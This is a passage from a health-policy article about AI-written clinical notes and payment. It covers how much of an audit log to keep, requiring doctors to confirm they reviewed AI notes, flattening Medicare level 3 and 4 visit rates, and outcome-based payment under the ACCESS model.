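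Record systems already keep text logs that supply much of the material for an audit, but practices still have to decide how much to keep. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer for health systems, asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He thinks prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audits even if they don't belong beside the doctor's note, but that keeping too much creates legal exposure.

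Ontario's auditor recommended a simpler label, a required confirmation that the doctor has reviewed the AI's note. The procurement agency agreed to study whether vendors can add one. A confirmation would make responsibility clearer, but a hurried doctor can confirm a note without reading it, just as they can sign one without reading it. No study seems to have tested whether either kind of label makes payments more accurate.

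### Paying less for documentation

Payers could also reduce how much an extra sentence in a note raises payment. Medicare has already tried this with its 2021 rules for visit levels and its newer risk model, and it will limit chart-review diagnoses in 2027. Dai and colleagues recommend going further by recalibrating risk models to track patients' true need.

A more drastic option is to pay the same for level 3 and level 4 visits. If each made up half of all visits, a flat rate of $115.40 would cost Medicare the same as its 2026 office rates, and adding the word "worsening" to a note would no longer raise the payment by $40. But a doctor with 80% of visits at level 4 would lose about $12 a visit, and might avoid complicated patients. A compromise would be to halve the difference between the two rates. This would cut the gain from a false level 4 code to about $20 and, with the penalty still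 at $364, lower the audit rate needed to deter it from 10% to about 5%.

Payment for results would rely on notes even less. Caroline Pearson, who directs PHTI, argues for it in an interview, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026). She worries more about AI that raises revenue per visit without improving care than about AI that lets doctors see more patients. Medicare's ACCESS model now pays technology companies directly for managing chronic disease if they meet set clinical outcomes. Its results aren't known yet, and companies could game outcomes too. A company paid for lower blood pressure could take three readings and report the lowest, or enroll patients whose pressure is easy to control. Provider groups already responsible for their patients' total costs have been slower to adopt AI than Pearson expected, apparently because they haven't seen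 convincing evidence that it improves outcomes and lowers those costs.
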